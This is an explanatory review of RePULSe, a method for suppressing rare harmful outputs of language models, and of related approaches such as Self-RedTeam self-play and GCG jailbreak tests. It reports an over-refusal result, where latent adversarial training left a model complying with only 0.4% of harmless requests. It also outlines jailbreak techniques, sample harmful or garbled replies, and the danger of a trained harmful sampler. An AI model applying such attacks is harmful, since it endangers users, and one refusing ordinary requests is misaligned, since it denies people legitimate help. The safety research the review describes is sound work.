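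The simpler version also restricts the choice of β. It did best with β between 0.3 and 1, while RePULSe usually did best between 5 and 30. At β = 5, a reply that scores −8 would receive a penalty of about 2 × 10¹⁷ points in the simpler version. RePULSe can use a β this large because it rescales the weights to sum to one for every prompt.

In preliminary tests, a fixed penalty for every output below a threshold performed about as well as the exponential one. A penalty that began at a reward of −3 reduced outputs below −5 more effectively than one that began at −5. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model generalizes, so learning to avoid mildly bad text also helps it avoid terrible text. Milder failures are also more common, so training includes more of them. Adding a reshaped reward to RePULSe itself brought no further improvement.

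### Searching for harmful prompts

Attacker-defender training searches for a prompt x that makes a harmful reply likely, whereas RePULSe takes the prompt as given and searches for a harmful reply y. For example, an attacker might find that wrapping a request in a fictional story makes the model comply half the time. RePULSe's sampler might find a reply recommending a poisonous mixture, which the model gives very occasionally when asked an innocent question about cleaning products.

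Attacker-defender training usually collects bad examples by having the defender answer the attacks and keeping the replies that a judge marks as harmful. Zhao and colleagues compare this to drawing from the threshold target by rejection, which means discarding every acceptable reply. The method is efficient when attacks often succeed, but when a prompt draws a harmful reply only once in a million tries, it has the same shortage of bad outputs as ordinary reinforcement learning.

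A recent example is Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. One language model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites a seed request, for example to hide a harmful purpose. As defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A separate judge model decides whether the request and the reply are harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The attacker wins if the reply is harmful or if the defender refuses a harmless request. Half of the 26,000 seed requests are harmless, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything.

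For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already received safety training, the share of requests that drew a harmful reply fell from 74.2% to 37.2% on one set of disguised harmful requests. A model trained only as defender, on a fixed set of requests, reached 50.5%. On another set the share fell from 16.9% to 8.0%, compared with 12.2% for the defender-only model, but the two methods performed about equally on a collection of well-known jailbreak prompts. The trained model also did better against attack programs from outside the game. PAIR, which refines a prompt repeatedly, succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

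Training the attacker and defender together, known as self-play, kept the attacks varied. No tactic exceeded 30% of attacks in self-play, whereas an attacker trained against a fixed defender relied on one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks. Self-play took about 44–48% longer than training the defender alone.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also compared Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training, which looks for harmful changes to a model's internal activations and trains the model to resist them. This nearly eliminated harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the model then complied with only 0.4% of harmless requests, down from 92.4%. With Self-RedTeam, it complied with 94.8%. Half of RePULSe's objective is the ordinary reward, which protects against blanket refusal only if the reward model scores needless refusals poorly.

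Self-RedTeam also has a theorem, which assumes that a refusal always scores zero and that the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. The defender could always refuse, so its average score must be at least zero. If some prompt gave the defender a negative score, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, which contradicts the equilibrium. So no prompt has a negative score, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the defender's reply to any prompt is safe. But if the defender chooses replies at random, this argument bounds only the average score for each prompt. A prompt that gets a good reply 999,999 times and a terrible one once still has a positive average.

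The attacker's training also tends to miss rare failures. The judge scores an attack by the reply the defender happens to give, so an attack that works once in 10,000 tries earns almost the same average reward as one that never works. The attacker therefore learns to find prompts that often make the defender fail. Those are the right prompts to find if malicious users are the main concern, but they are a small part of what a chatbot receives in ordinary use.

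The two approaches could work together. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could supply difficult prompts and the sampler could generate more harmful replies to each. Their training set already mixes adversarial and ordinary prompts. The sampler might also help the attacker. For a given prompt, the average of p(y | x)/q(y | x) over the sampler's draws, counting acceptable replies as zero, estimates the main model's failure probability. If the sampler covers the main kinds of failure, this estimate could distinguish a prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries from one that fails once in a billion, and the attacker could use the difference as a reward. Neither team has tested such a combination.

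### Obtaining bad outputs without a second policy

The simplest source of bad outputs is a fixed list. Methods for removing unwanted knowledge from a model generally start from a known set of texts to forget, and direct preference optimization uses stored pairs of better and worse outputs. Both save computation by not searching for bad outputs during training. Zhao and colleagues object that such training may not generalize to failures missing from the data. A list also becomes outdated as the model changes, because the model's most likely failures are no longer the ones listed.

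Training on the model's own recent failures fixes the second problem. A developer samples from the current model, keeps the outputs that fail a test, and trains the model to make them less likely. Because the model produced every example itself, no effort goes into suppressing text it would never write. Early in training, when failures are common, this may be the better use of computing time. Later, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, failures become too rare for sampling to find many of them.

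More varied sampling produces somewhat more harmful outputs. The usual method is to raise the temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. This raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T, so at T = 2, odds of 1 to 10,000 become 1 to 100. But a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely whether or not they are harmful.

Suppose the first token of a refusal has probability 0.9994, a compliant "Sure" has probability 0.0001, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.0005 equally. At a sampling temperature of 2, "Sure" rises to 0.17%, a 17-fold increase, but nonsense rises from 0.05% to 83%. A developer can reduce nonsense by cutting off the least likely tokens, and reduce near-copies by selecting replies that differ from one another. A sampler trained to produce low-reward replies still has a clear advantage, because it directs the search towards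 harm and variety alone doesn't.

A prompt can provide that direction without extra training. A developer can ask the model itself for bad answers and use them as negative examples.

Harmful text could be harder to obtain this way. A safety-trained model may refuse to write it on request, while most models will readily write a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The requested text may also differ from the model's spontaneous failures. If the prompted model takes the place of the sampler, the importance weight of an output is

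p(y | x) · φ(x, y) / p(y | x, instruction)

An openly villainous reply would be likely with the instruction and almost impossible without it, so it would get a tiny weight. If nearly all requested replies were like this, one or two of the others would dominate the estimate. The same parameters also produce replies with and without the instruction, so training the model to make harmful replies less likely might gradually make it refuse the instruction as well. A separate sampler avoids this dependence and can adapt as the main model's failures change. A developer without the resources for one could start with prompting, or with steering a model's internal activations to make it unsafe.

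### Controlling where the probability goes

These methods all supply bad outputs, but none determines which outputs should gain the probability that the bad ones lose. Targeted negative training, the method of Zhang and colleagues, addresses this. It starts with the model's own generations, with the unwanted tokens marked. At each marked position, it takes the original model's next-token distribution, sets the unwanted token's probability to zero, and scales up all the others by the same factor. It then trains the model to match this new distribution at marked positions and the original distribution at unmarked ones.

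Suppose an insult has probability 0.2 at some position, a common polite word has 0.6 and a rarer polite word has 0.2. The targeted method's goal is to remove the insult and give the polite words 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps their original ratio of three to one. Gradient ascent on the insult's loss instead raises each polite word's logit in proportion to its probability. After one large step, in which the insult's logit falls by 0.8, the insult has probability 0.06 and the common word has 0.77, while the rarer word has dropped to 0.17 even though it is harmless.

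Targeted negative training needs examples of the failure, so it does not solve the search problem. But it could replace gradient ascent in RePULSe, which allows any loss that lowers the probability of the sampler's outputs. The main obstacle is that a reward model usually scores a whole reply without identifying the tokens at fault. A developer can easily mark the tokens in an insult, but it isn't clear which ones to mark in a set of dangerous instructions whose sentences are each harmless alone.

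## What did the experiments find?

All the experimental evidence on RePULSe comes from the paper that introduced it, which Zhao and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. There seem to be no published replications, critiques or follow-up tests by other groups. The researchers ran a toy experiment, in which they could calculate the probability of a bad output exactly, and two larger ones, in which they had to estimate it from samples.

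### A test with two-token outputs

The main model in the toy experiment was DistilGPT2, a compressed version of the early language model GPT-2. Zhao and colleagues trained it on a single prompt, "This man is a", and let it add at most two tokens. The reward came from a classifier that scores how toxic a text is. An output counted as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, most of them swear words.

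Two tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 make some 2.5 billion possible outputs, but finding the total probability of the bad ones takes only about 50,000 evaluations of the model. If B is the set of listed tokens, that probability is

P(bad) = Σ p(y₁), over y₁ in B, + Σ p(y₁) · p(y₂ in B | y₁), over y₁ not in B

One evaluation gives the probability of every first token. For each first token outside B, one more evaluation gives the probability that a listed token comes next. The result is exact however small the probability is, whereas sampling can only estimate it.

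RLOO and PPO, the ordinary reinforcement learning methods, quickly reduced the probability of a bad output and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it throughout training and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward. The researchers plotted the logarithm of the probability against the number of samples drawn, and a 1/t decline appears to level off on such a plot. The curves therefore fit the theory, although the experiment doesn't test the formula itself.

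The equal average reward is less impressive than it sounds, because nothing in the reward required outputs to make sense. Near the end of training, the main model typically produced "member member" or "contributor contributor", which the classifier scored as harmless. The sampler typically produced "member ass" or "contributor ass". It kept the main model's usual first word and changed the second, as expected when the target distribution is built from the main model. The sampler's outputs don't count as bad, because "ass" is not on the list.

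Zhao and colleagues also ran the toy experiment with a KL penalty. With λ = 10, a very high value, the main model kept writing varied, sensible phrases such as "good man" and "college professor". Over three training runs, RePULSe reached lower probabilities of bad outputs than the reshaped reward did, at a similar average return. With λ = 0.1 or 1, the results were essentially the same as without a penalty.

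### The two larger experiments

The larger experiments used chat models and a wide range of prompts.

| | SmolLM experiment | Llama experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Maximum output length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Definition of a bad output | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
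| KL coefficient λ | 0.2 | 2 |
| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |
| Test outputs per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The SmolLM model has 135 million parameters and the Llama model about a billion. The 20,000 training prompts were a mix of ordinary instructions and prompts from ALERT, a collection designed to provoke unsafe replies. The test prompts came from the same sources, but the models had not trained on them.

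Zhao and colleagues chose the reward thresholds by reading outputs. They made the thresholds low enough that most outputs below them were egregiously bad, accepting that this would miss some undesirable text. Higher thresholds would have included many nonsensical or irrelevant replies, which tend to score poorly, but not as poorly as the egregious ones.

They compared RePULSe with four other methods:

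- RLOO is what remains of RePULSe when the push-down weight α is zero, so this comparison shows the effect of the whole added term.
- PPO shows whether a different reinforcement learning algorithm would do as well. It performed much like RLOO.
- RLOO with the reshaped reward r − α · exp(−βr) shows how much a heavier penalty on low rewards can achieve without a new source of samples.
- The last baseline keeps RePULSe's loss and target distribution but uses the main model as its own sampler, so it isolates the contribution of the trained sampler.

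The baselines made four passes through the training prompts and RePULSe made two, to offset the cost of running the sampler.

### Reading the frontier

Each method has settings, such as α, that trade return against safety, so a single pair of numbers can't summarise it. Zhao and colleagues plotted each configuration as a point, with average return on the horizontal axis and the proportion of bad outputs on the vertical axis. Points closer to the lower right are better. A method's Pareto frontier is the line through its configurations that no other configuration beats on both measures.

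For example, suppose configuration A has an average return of 2.0 and produces 8 bad outputs in 10,000, B has a return of 1.9 and produces 3, and C has a return of 1.8 and produces 5. C is not on the frontier because B has a higher return and produces fewer bad outputs. A and B are both on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on how much return a developer would give up for safety. One method improves on another's frontier if it produces fewer bad outputs at the same return, or has a higher return at the same rate of bad outputs.

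In the SmolLM experiment, RePULSe improved the frontier where bad outputs were least common. A developer willing to give up some return for a very low failure rate would do better with RePULSe, but one who wanted the highest return would gain little or nothing. One would expect this if the sampler's advantage lies in finding failures that the main model seldom produces. RePULSe also improved the frontier in the Llama experiment. Its advantage was larger in both experiments when every method made the same number of updates to the main model.

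RePULSe achieved a better frontier than the version without a trained sampler. This is the most informative comparison because the two methods have the same objective in theory but draw samples for the added term from different sources. The gain therefore can't come only from penalising low rewards more heavily.

Methods with more settings to adjust have an advantage when frontiers are compared, because each extra configuration is another chance to land on the frontier. RePULSe has more settings than plain RLOO, including the sampler's learning rate. The researchers could also vary α and β for the reshaped reward and for the version without a trained sampler, so comparing RePULSe with those is fairer than comparing it with plain RLOO. For every method, they searched coarsely, changing a setting by a factor of about three at a time and usually testing each change on three to five runs. The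 final comparison used the full 10 or 5 runs.

RePULSe's results also depended on the size of the KL penalty, λ. Zhao and colleagues chose relatively high values so that training could come fairly close to convergence with limited computing power. In trials with lower penalties, where convergence takes longer, RePULSe could still beat baselines that made two passes through the data, as it did, but was far behind baselines that made four. They expect RePULSe would overtake these baselines if training ran long enough, as it did in the toy experiment without a penalty, but they lacked the computing power to check.

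### How rare the failures were

The researchers repeated the comparison using CVaR, the average reward of the worst outputs, instead of the proportion of outputs below the threshold. They used the worst 0.01% of outputs for SmolLM and the worst 0.3% for Llama. CVaR measures how bad the worst outputs are, whereas the threshold test treats rewards of −5.1 and −7 alike. The conclusions were similar, although for SmolLM, RePULSe improved the frontier mainly at higher values of β, as one would expect from a measure of the very worst outputs.

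Zhao and colleagues chose these percentages so that the covered outputs would have rewards similar to those of the outputs below the thresholds. This suggests that very roughly one in 10,000 of SmolLM's outputs and three in 1,000 of Llama's were bad. At those rates, testing one run would find about five bad outputs for SmolLM and 30 for Llama, and testing all the runs of a configuration would find about 50 and 150. Random error on these totals is about 14% and 8%, so the experiments can detect a halving of the failure rate.

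These experiments cannot show how RePULSe performs on much rarer failures. If a trained SmolLM model failed once in a million outputs, the ten test runs together would contain an average of 0.5 bad outputs. The toy experiment can measure probabilities that small, but only for a list of swear words after one prompt.

Failures in the Llama experiment were also common enough to appear regularly in ordinary training. With 80 outputs per batch and a failure rate of three in 1,000, about one batch in five would include a failure. The starting model was unusually prone to failure as well. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave it 313 harmful requests. It answered 16.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most probable next token, compared with at most 1.6% for four larger models.

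The Llama result is only weak evidence that a sampler helps with failures that almost never occur in ordinary training. With λ = 2, even the distribution with the highest return can still produce a noticeable share of bad outputs. The experiment may mainly show that RePULSe gives up less return than the other methods when it pushes the failure rate below that level. The SmolLM experiment is closer to the problem the method is meant to solve, since at the estimated rate only about one batch in 40 would contain a bad output.

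### A failure in training the sampler

The results also depend on the sampler's update rule. The most direct rule, distributional policy gradient, raises the sampler's log-probability of its own outputs in proportion to their importance weights. It worked about as well as the researchers' preferred rule in the toy experiment, but gave a worse trade-off in the larger ones.

Zhao and colleagues traced a failure to batches in which the sampler wrote the same output every time. If it gives five identical replies to a prompt, each has a weight of one fifth after rescaling, however well or poorly the reply represents the target distribution. The direct update then makes that reply more likely, so the next batch is more likely to consist of five copies of it. The sampler can end up producing a single bad reply, and training then continues without penalizing the main model's other failures.

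The preferred update subtracts a second term that averages to zero over many samples, much like the baseline in REINFORCE. When all the replies are identical, this term cancels the first term, so the sampler does not change. The correction stops the feedback loop but does not by itself push the sampler toward other kinds of failure.

### Resistance to optimised attacks

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could withstand an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker adds a short string of tokens to a prompt and repeatedly replaces tokens in that string, using the model's gradients to find changes that make a chosen reply more likely. The attack requires access to the model's weights, and the resulting strings are usually gibberish.

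The researchers chose ten held-out prompts by hand, including requests for insults, help with tax fraud and a false story about the Dalai Lama. For each prompt, they wrote the opening of a compliant reply as the target, such as "Here are some ways to commit tax fraud in Portugal:". The attack optimised a ten-token suffix for 250 steps. They then drew 1,000 replies to the altered prompt and counted the attack as successful if any reply scored below the threshold for a bad output.

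This standard is demanding because an attack succeeds 63% of the time if the altered prompt produces a bad reply once in 1,000 tries, and about 10% of the time if it does so once in 10,000. The test therefore suits a method meant to suppress rare outputs. A more common test that draws one reply per attack would miss most of these failures.

RePULSe appeared to reduce the attack's success rate. For SmolLM, it gave a better trade-off between return and robustness than the baselines, and for Llama the improvement appeared at higher values of α. One plausible reason is that the sampler often begins its replies to harmful requests with the kind of compliant opening the attack is meant to produce, so training has already made such openings less likely.

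Ten prompts can show a large difference between methods on those prompts, but they give little information about prompts in general. Each prompt accounts for ten percentage points of the success rate in a single run. If attacks succeed on five of ten randomly chosen prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on all such prompts runs from about 19% to 81%. Repeating the training 5 or 10 times reduces the uncertainty from random variation in training, but not the uncertainty from testing only ten prompts. The researchers also chose these prompts deliberately, so they are not a random sample.

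Some of the successes were not very dangerous. For one prompt, SmolLM listed "common vaccines that permanently modify your DNA" and began with tetracycline, an antibiotic. The reply is false and scored badly, but this is a different kind of failure from giving usable instructions for a crime.

### What the models wrote

The paper includes replies to six test prompts, four harmful and two harmless, from the samplers and main models near the end of training.

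The samplers generally complied with the harmful requests. The SmolLM sampler's answer to a question about stealing cryptocurrency described the question as a "fascinating thought experiment" and such theft as lucrative. The Llama sampler produced lists of methods, but these were often garbled. For example, its instructions for stealing a car included a step that assumed the thief already had the keys.

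The Llama main model refused all four harmful requests outright. The SmolLM main model's four replies to harmful requests each reached the 20-token limit before either refusing or answering. Its reply to the same request about cryptocurrency called the question great, stated that as a neutral AI it had no personal experiences or opinions, and ended at the word "but". The other three were similar. The SmolLM experiment may therefore largely measure how replies begin. A model could score well by learning to open with a long, harmless preamble, because a 20-token test would not show what came next.

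The samplers' answers to harmless prompts tended towards nonsense. When asked about the health benefits of drinking water, the Llama sampler listed twelve metals and then wrote that "Bacteria from the mouth can cause digestion". Its instructions for using a plunger were mostly sensible but included a caulk gun among the materials. The main models answered both questions more normally, although the Llama model mistakenly advised making sure the drain was free of blockages before plunging it.

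Reward models give low scores to incoherent text as well as harmful text, so a sampler trained on those scores will target both. On ordinary prompts, much of the push-down term's effect may therefore be to make the main model more coherent. In these examples, the closest thing to a harmful answer to an innocent question was the SmolLM sampler's description of drinking water as "a simple and natural alternative to traditional medications".

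## What does the sampler cost in compute, and would it work on larger models?

Zhao and colleagues estimate that RePULSe takes roughly twice as much computing time as ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of updates to the main model. The developer needs the sampler only during training, so running the finished model takes no more computing time than if it had been trained without one.

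### What a training step costs

Most of the extra time goes into generating a second set of replies. At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning generates one set from the main model, while RePULSe also generates an equally large set from the sampler, so the reward model has twice as many replies to score. Generation is slow because a language model needs one pass through its network for every token, so a 100-token reply takes 100 passes, one after another.

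Calculating the importance weights also requires the main model's probability for each of the sampler's outputs. This is much faster than generating text, because the text already exists and the model can process all its tokens in parallel in a single pass. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained samplers to measure how often a model produces rare outputs. They found that an importance-weighted output from a sampler took 10–14% longer than an ordinary one.

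An earlier design by an overlapping team, described in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao et al., 2024), needed more compute. It multiplied the main model's probability for each token by a learned correction. If a separate network supplied the correction, both networks had to run for every token generated. RePULSe trains the sampler as a language model in its own right and calculates the correction afterwards, by dividing the sampler's token probabilities by the main model's.

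The sampler is also a second model to store and update. For each parameter, the computer stores the value, its gradient and two running averages used by the Adam optimiser. At four bytes per number, this takes about 16 gigabytes for a sampler with a billion parameters and over a terabyte for one with 70 billion. Yang and colleagues reduced the memory needed by freezing the original model and training only a small set of additional weights, a technique called LoRA. In their preliminary tests, this worked about as well as training every weight. RePULSe could probably use one frozen starting model with two sets of additional weights, one for the main model and one for the sampler.

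### Half as many updates

To keep compute similar across methods, Zhao and colleagues had each one generate the same total number of outputs. For the SmolLM experiment, their settings imply the following totals per run.

| | Baselines | RePULSe |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the 20,000 prompts | 4 | 2 |
| Outputs from the main model | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Outputs from the sampler | 0 | 200,000 |
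| Updates to the main model | 1,600 | 800 |

RePULSe reached its better frontier with half as many updates to the main model. The comparison slightly favours RePULSe because it counts outputs and leaves out the extra compute needed to use each of the sampler's outputs in gradient calculations for both models.

RePULSe's advantage was larger when the baselines also made only two passes. That comparison shows how much the sampler improves each update, but it doesn't account for the compute the sampler uses. For a developer with a fixed budget, the comparison at equal numbers of outputs is more relevant.

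The baselines improved only modestly between two passes and four, so little was lost by stopping RePULSe at two. The 1/t decline helps explain this, because once ordinary reinforcement learning reaches its slow phase, doubling the number of updates only halves the probability of a bad output, and the floor under the KL penalty can make the gain even smaller. Judged by failure rate alone, a sampler is worth the extra compute if it leaves less than half the failure rate that the same number of ordinary updates would.

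When training was far from finished, the sampler's benefit did not make up for the compute it used. In the trials with weaker KL penalties, baselines with the full four passes ended well ahead. Developers of larger models may well stop training while the reward is still rising, and using half the compute on a sampler could then produce a worse model.

One way around this might be to start with ordinary reinforcement learning and add the sampler only when progress slows. When Zhao and colleagues varied α during training, only the final value mattered much, so early suppression may be unnecessary. But nobody has measured how long a sampler added late would need to learn.

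### Run times and tuning

Training the SmolLM model took about two hours on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. Each Llama run took slightly over four hours on four GPUs, or about 16 GPU-hours. Testing resistance to optimised attacks added about 40 minutes per run for either model. Each Llama point on the frontier plot took about 80 GPU-hours to train, because each configuration was run five times.

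Tuning can take much more compute than the sampler. Plain RLOO has one setting to tune, the learning rate. RePULSe adds α, β and a learning rate for the sampler. If a developer tried three values of every setting in every combination, RLOO would need three configurations and RePULSe 81. With three Llama runs per configuration, RLOO would take 144 GPU-hours and RePULSe almost 3,900. Zhao and colleagues avoided most of this with a coarse search, but they note that they still used far more compute in total than the final runs took.

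Some of these settings may carry over between models. The best values of α fell in a narrow range, and a developer could make a first guess at β from the scale of the reward model's scores. The sampler's learning rate carried over badly. It was between 0.00001 and 0.00003 for SmolLM but 0.0000003 for Llama. For a very large model, where even one full run takes a lot of compute, a developer would have to choose most of these values from smaller experiments.

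### Finding failures in a well-trained model

The sampler can start as a copy of the main model, and it learns only from its own outputs. If none of them is harmful, the reward gives little indication of what a harmful output would look like. Zhao and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when the starting model is better trained.

The sampler could find harmful replies easily at the start of the Llama experiment. Angell and colleagues found that 16.6% of the original model's replies to harmful requests were harmful. If every reply had that chance of being harmful, a set of four would contain at least one harmful reply 52% of the time. That would fall to 6% at a rate of 1.6%, the highest among their four larger models, and to 0.004% at a rate of one in 100,000.

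Even when every reply in a set is a refusal, the exponential target favours the lowest-scoring ones, which might only be rude or garbled. A sampler that starts from a very reliable model could therefore spend a long time learning to write worse refusals and might never find the replies that comply.

The sampler also gets few attempts at each prompt. Over two passes, it writes ten replies to each training prompt in the SmolLM experiment and eight in the Llama experiment, so it has to generalize from failures on some prompts to failures on others. Yang and colleagues trained each of their samplers on one prompt and one kind of rare output, with 38,400 attempts. For a model with 2.6 billion parameters and ten-token outputs, training one sampler took about 45 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, training a separate sampler for each of 20,000 prompts would take about 15,000 GPU-hours. Sharing one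 sampler across prompts makes RePULSe practical, but that sampler may easily miss a rare failure peculiar to one prompt.

Another test by Yang and colleagues suggests that a sampler may learn little from its own outputs. To make GPT-2 produce a chosen token more often, they scored each output by how probable that token was at every position, kept the best 15% of outputs, and trained the sampler to make these more likely, using importance weights. A token that originally appeared in about six of every 10,000 outputs became only 1.6 times as common. Another, which had appeared once in 87,000 outputs, appeared once in 64,000 draws from the trained sampler. Without the importance weights, the sampler concentrated too heavily on the few outputs it had already found.

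These tests show that a score pointing in the right direction may not be enough, but RePULSe would not necessarily fail in the same way. It uses a different target and update, and each test involved only one training run. Iterative Unalignment, the main method of Yang and colleagues, needs no observed failures because it follows the gradient of a score calculated from the sampler's token probabilities. A reward model that scores finished text does not directly provide such a gradient.

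A developer could first try simpler changes, such as using adversarial prompts to produce more failures to learn from. The sampler could also start from a version of the model without safety training, though its failures might differ from those of the main model. The RePULSe algorithm already allows several sampler updates for each update to the main model, but Zhao and colleagues used only one. Each additional sampler update needs another set of outputs, so with three sampler updates per step, a fixed compute budget would allow only a quarter as many main-model updates as ordinary training.

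A sampler that finds failures still has to keep searching, because its target changes whenever the main model does. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the high KL penalties in their experiments made the search easier by keeping the outputs varied. They leave better exploration methods to future work.

### How output length affects the weights

Longer outputs make it harder to keep the importance weights even. The part of the weight that compares the two models is a product with one factor per generated token:

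p(y | x) / q(y | x) = [p(y₁ | x) / q(y₁ | x)] × [p(y₂ | x, y₁) / q(y₂ | x, y₁)] × …

Small mismatches therefore accumulate over the length of the output. The length of the prompt adds no factors, since neither model generates it.

A common measure of how evenly the weights w are spread over N outputs is the effective share:

(Σ w)² / (N · Σ w²)

This share equals 1 when all the weights are equal and 1/N when one output has all the weight. If the share is 37%, then 100 weighted outputs are about as informative as 37 drawn directly from the target distribution.

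Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with standard deviation s. Over T tokens, the variances add up to v = T · s². If the total is roughly normal with mean m, the average weight is exp(m + v/2) and the average squared weight is exp(2m + 2v). For a large sample, the effective share is then

exp(m + v/2)² / exp(2m + 2v) = exp(−v) = exp(−T · s²)

With s = 0.1, meaning that the ratio at each token typically differs from its usual value by about 10%, the results are:

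| Output length | v | Effective share | Outputs needed to equal one exact sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.2 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 100 tokens | 1 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 |

Zhao and colleagues used the first two lengths as limits in their larger experiments. Many current models write thousands of tokens per request. To keep the share at 37% for 1,000 tokens, the sampler would have to match its target about three times as closely at every token, reducing s to about 0.03.

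The value s = 0.1 is only an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. At s = 0.2, the share for 100 tokens is 1.8%. The formula also assumes that tokens vary independently, all outputs have the same length, and the reward adds no variation.

The mismatches at different tokens are probably not independent. *Power-SMC* (2026) studies how to sample from a sharpened version of a model's distribution, which makes likely outputs more likely. Even with the best possible probabilities at each token, outputs with stretches where the model is confident gain weight relative to outputs with stretches where it is uncertain. If something similar happens in RePULSe, the mismatches within an output will tend to be in the same direction. A correlation of only 0.01 between the mismatches at every pair of tokens would reduce the share for 100 tokens from 37% to 14%.

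Unequal lengths can also greatly reduce the effective share. In a controlled test in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), every token lowered an output's weight by the same amount, so outputs that stopped early kept more weight than those still in progress. This alone reduced the effective share to 8.4%, and correcting for length raised it to 99.7%. RePULSe avoids this error because it compares only finished outputs. But the logarithm of p/q still falls, on average, with each token the sampler writes, so differences in length will make the weights less even.

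The reward can matter more than either, because when β is high, even a small difference in reward changes the weight by a large factor unless the two models' probabilities offset it. Five outputs could therefore have very uneven weights even at 20 tokens.

RePULSe would still partly work with uneven weights. If one output in a set of five has nearly all the weight, the main model is still trained against that output, which will usually be a bad one if the sampler is good. But the updates become noisier, and more of them target text that the main model would almost never write. Generating more outputs per prompt would help at 100 tokens but would be infeasible at 1,000 if the 22,000 in the table is even roughly right.

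According to *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026), the usual remedy for long outputs is to apply a separate correction to each token. This avoids the long product and gives more stable gradients, but it only approximates the correct average. It seems poorly suited to RePULSe, where the weight must reflect how likely the main model is to write the whole output. If a reply contained one phrase that the main model would almost never use, a token-by-token correction would give that phrase little weight but still lower the probability of the ordinary words around it.

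Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that a sampler can work with moderately long outputs. They counted how many outputs their trained samplers needed to estimate the probability of a rare token to within a factor of ten, 95% of the time. For tokens that GPT-2 produced less than once in 10 million outputs, the samplers needed an average of 349 outputs at a length of 10 tokens, 255 at 30 and 1,103 at 50. With the 2.6-billion-parameter model, they needed 1,445 at 10 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that this model's larger vocabulary may partly explain the increase. These are good results for such rare tokens, but harmful answers are much harder to specify than a single token, and the outputs were still short.

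### The risk of keeping a harmful model

A sampler for a highly capable model would also be highly capable, and it would be trained to favour harmful output. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it could do serious damage if someone released, stole or leaked it. They consider the danger small for their own models, which are not capable enough to do much harm. They also observe that the sampler generally produces fewer undesirable outputs as the main model learns to avoid them.

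Their main reply is that the method gives people no new ability, since anyone who can run reinforcement learning on a model can already get something similar by reversing the sign of the reward. The 2024 paper by Zhao et al. had already shown that a related method could effectively sample undesirable outputs from a pretrained model.

The reply is convincing for models whose weights are public, because attackers can already retrain them. It is weaker for a company that keeps its weights secret. Outsiders cannot reverse the reward on a model they don't have, and the company would be creating a harmful version that need not otherwise exist. Anyone who stole the sampler would have that harmful version without having to retrain the main model.

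How useful the sampler would be to a criminal depends largely on the reward model. The Llama sampler's garbled instructions would be little help to a car thief. But a reward model that gave its lowest scores to accurate, usable instructions for serious crimes would make RePULSe better at suppressing them and also produce a more dangerous sampler. That sampler and its stored outputs would need at least as much protection as the main model, and the developer could delete them when training ends.

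## Does pushing down rare outputs make training unstable?

When gradient ascent lowers the probability of one output, most of that probability moves to whatever was already most likely. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect. It is worst when the suppressed output is already improbable, which is the case RePULSe is meant to handle.

### The squeezing effect

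Suppose a model has four possible next tokens, and training pushes down the least likely one. Gradient ascent lowers that token's logit by η · (1 − p), where p is the token's probability, and raises each other token's logit by η times its own probability. With η = 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Token | Before | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.7 | 0.791 | 0.939 |
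| Second | 0.25 | 0.180 | 0.054 |
| Third | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.007 |
| Suppressed | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.000006 |

In the first step, the suppressed token's probability falls by only 0.0008, but the most likely token's probability rises by 0.09. Nearly all of that increase comes from the two harmless tokens ranked between them. After three steps, the suppressed token is about 160 times rarer, but the second most likely token has fallen from 25% to 5%.

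Pushing down a common token takes less probability from the tokens that weren't targeted. If the same step acts on the token with probability 0.25, the most likely token gains 0.19. Of this, 0.175 comes from the suppressed token and only 0.017 from the other two.

For small steps there is a simple rule. A harmless token gains probability only if its own probability is higher than

(sum of all the squared probabilities) − (probability of the suppressed token)

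In the example, this cut-off is 0.55, so only the most likely token gains probability. If the target is the 0.25 token instead, the cut-off drops to 0.30. If all tokens are equally likely, the cut-off is zero and every harmless token gains, so squeezing happens only if the model already gives some tokens much higher probability than others.

Ren analyzes a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. In this model, the suppressed output is guaranteed to lose probability and the most likely alternative is guaranteed to gain it. Ren describes the other effects as trends. Unlikely alternatives tend to lose probability, and they tend to lose more when the distribution is more concentrated or the suppressed output is rarer.

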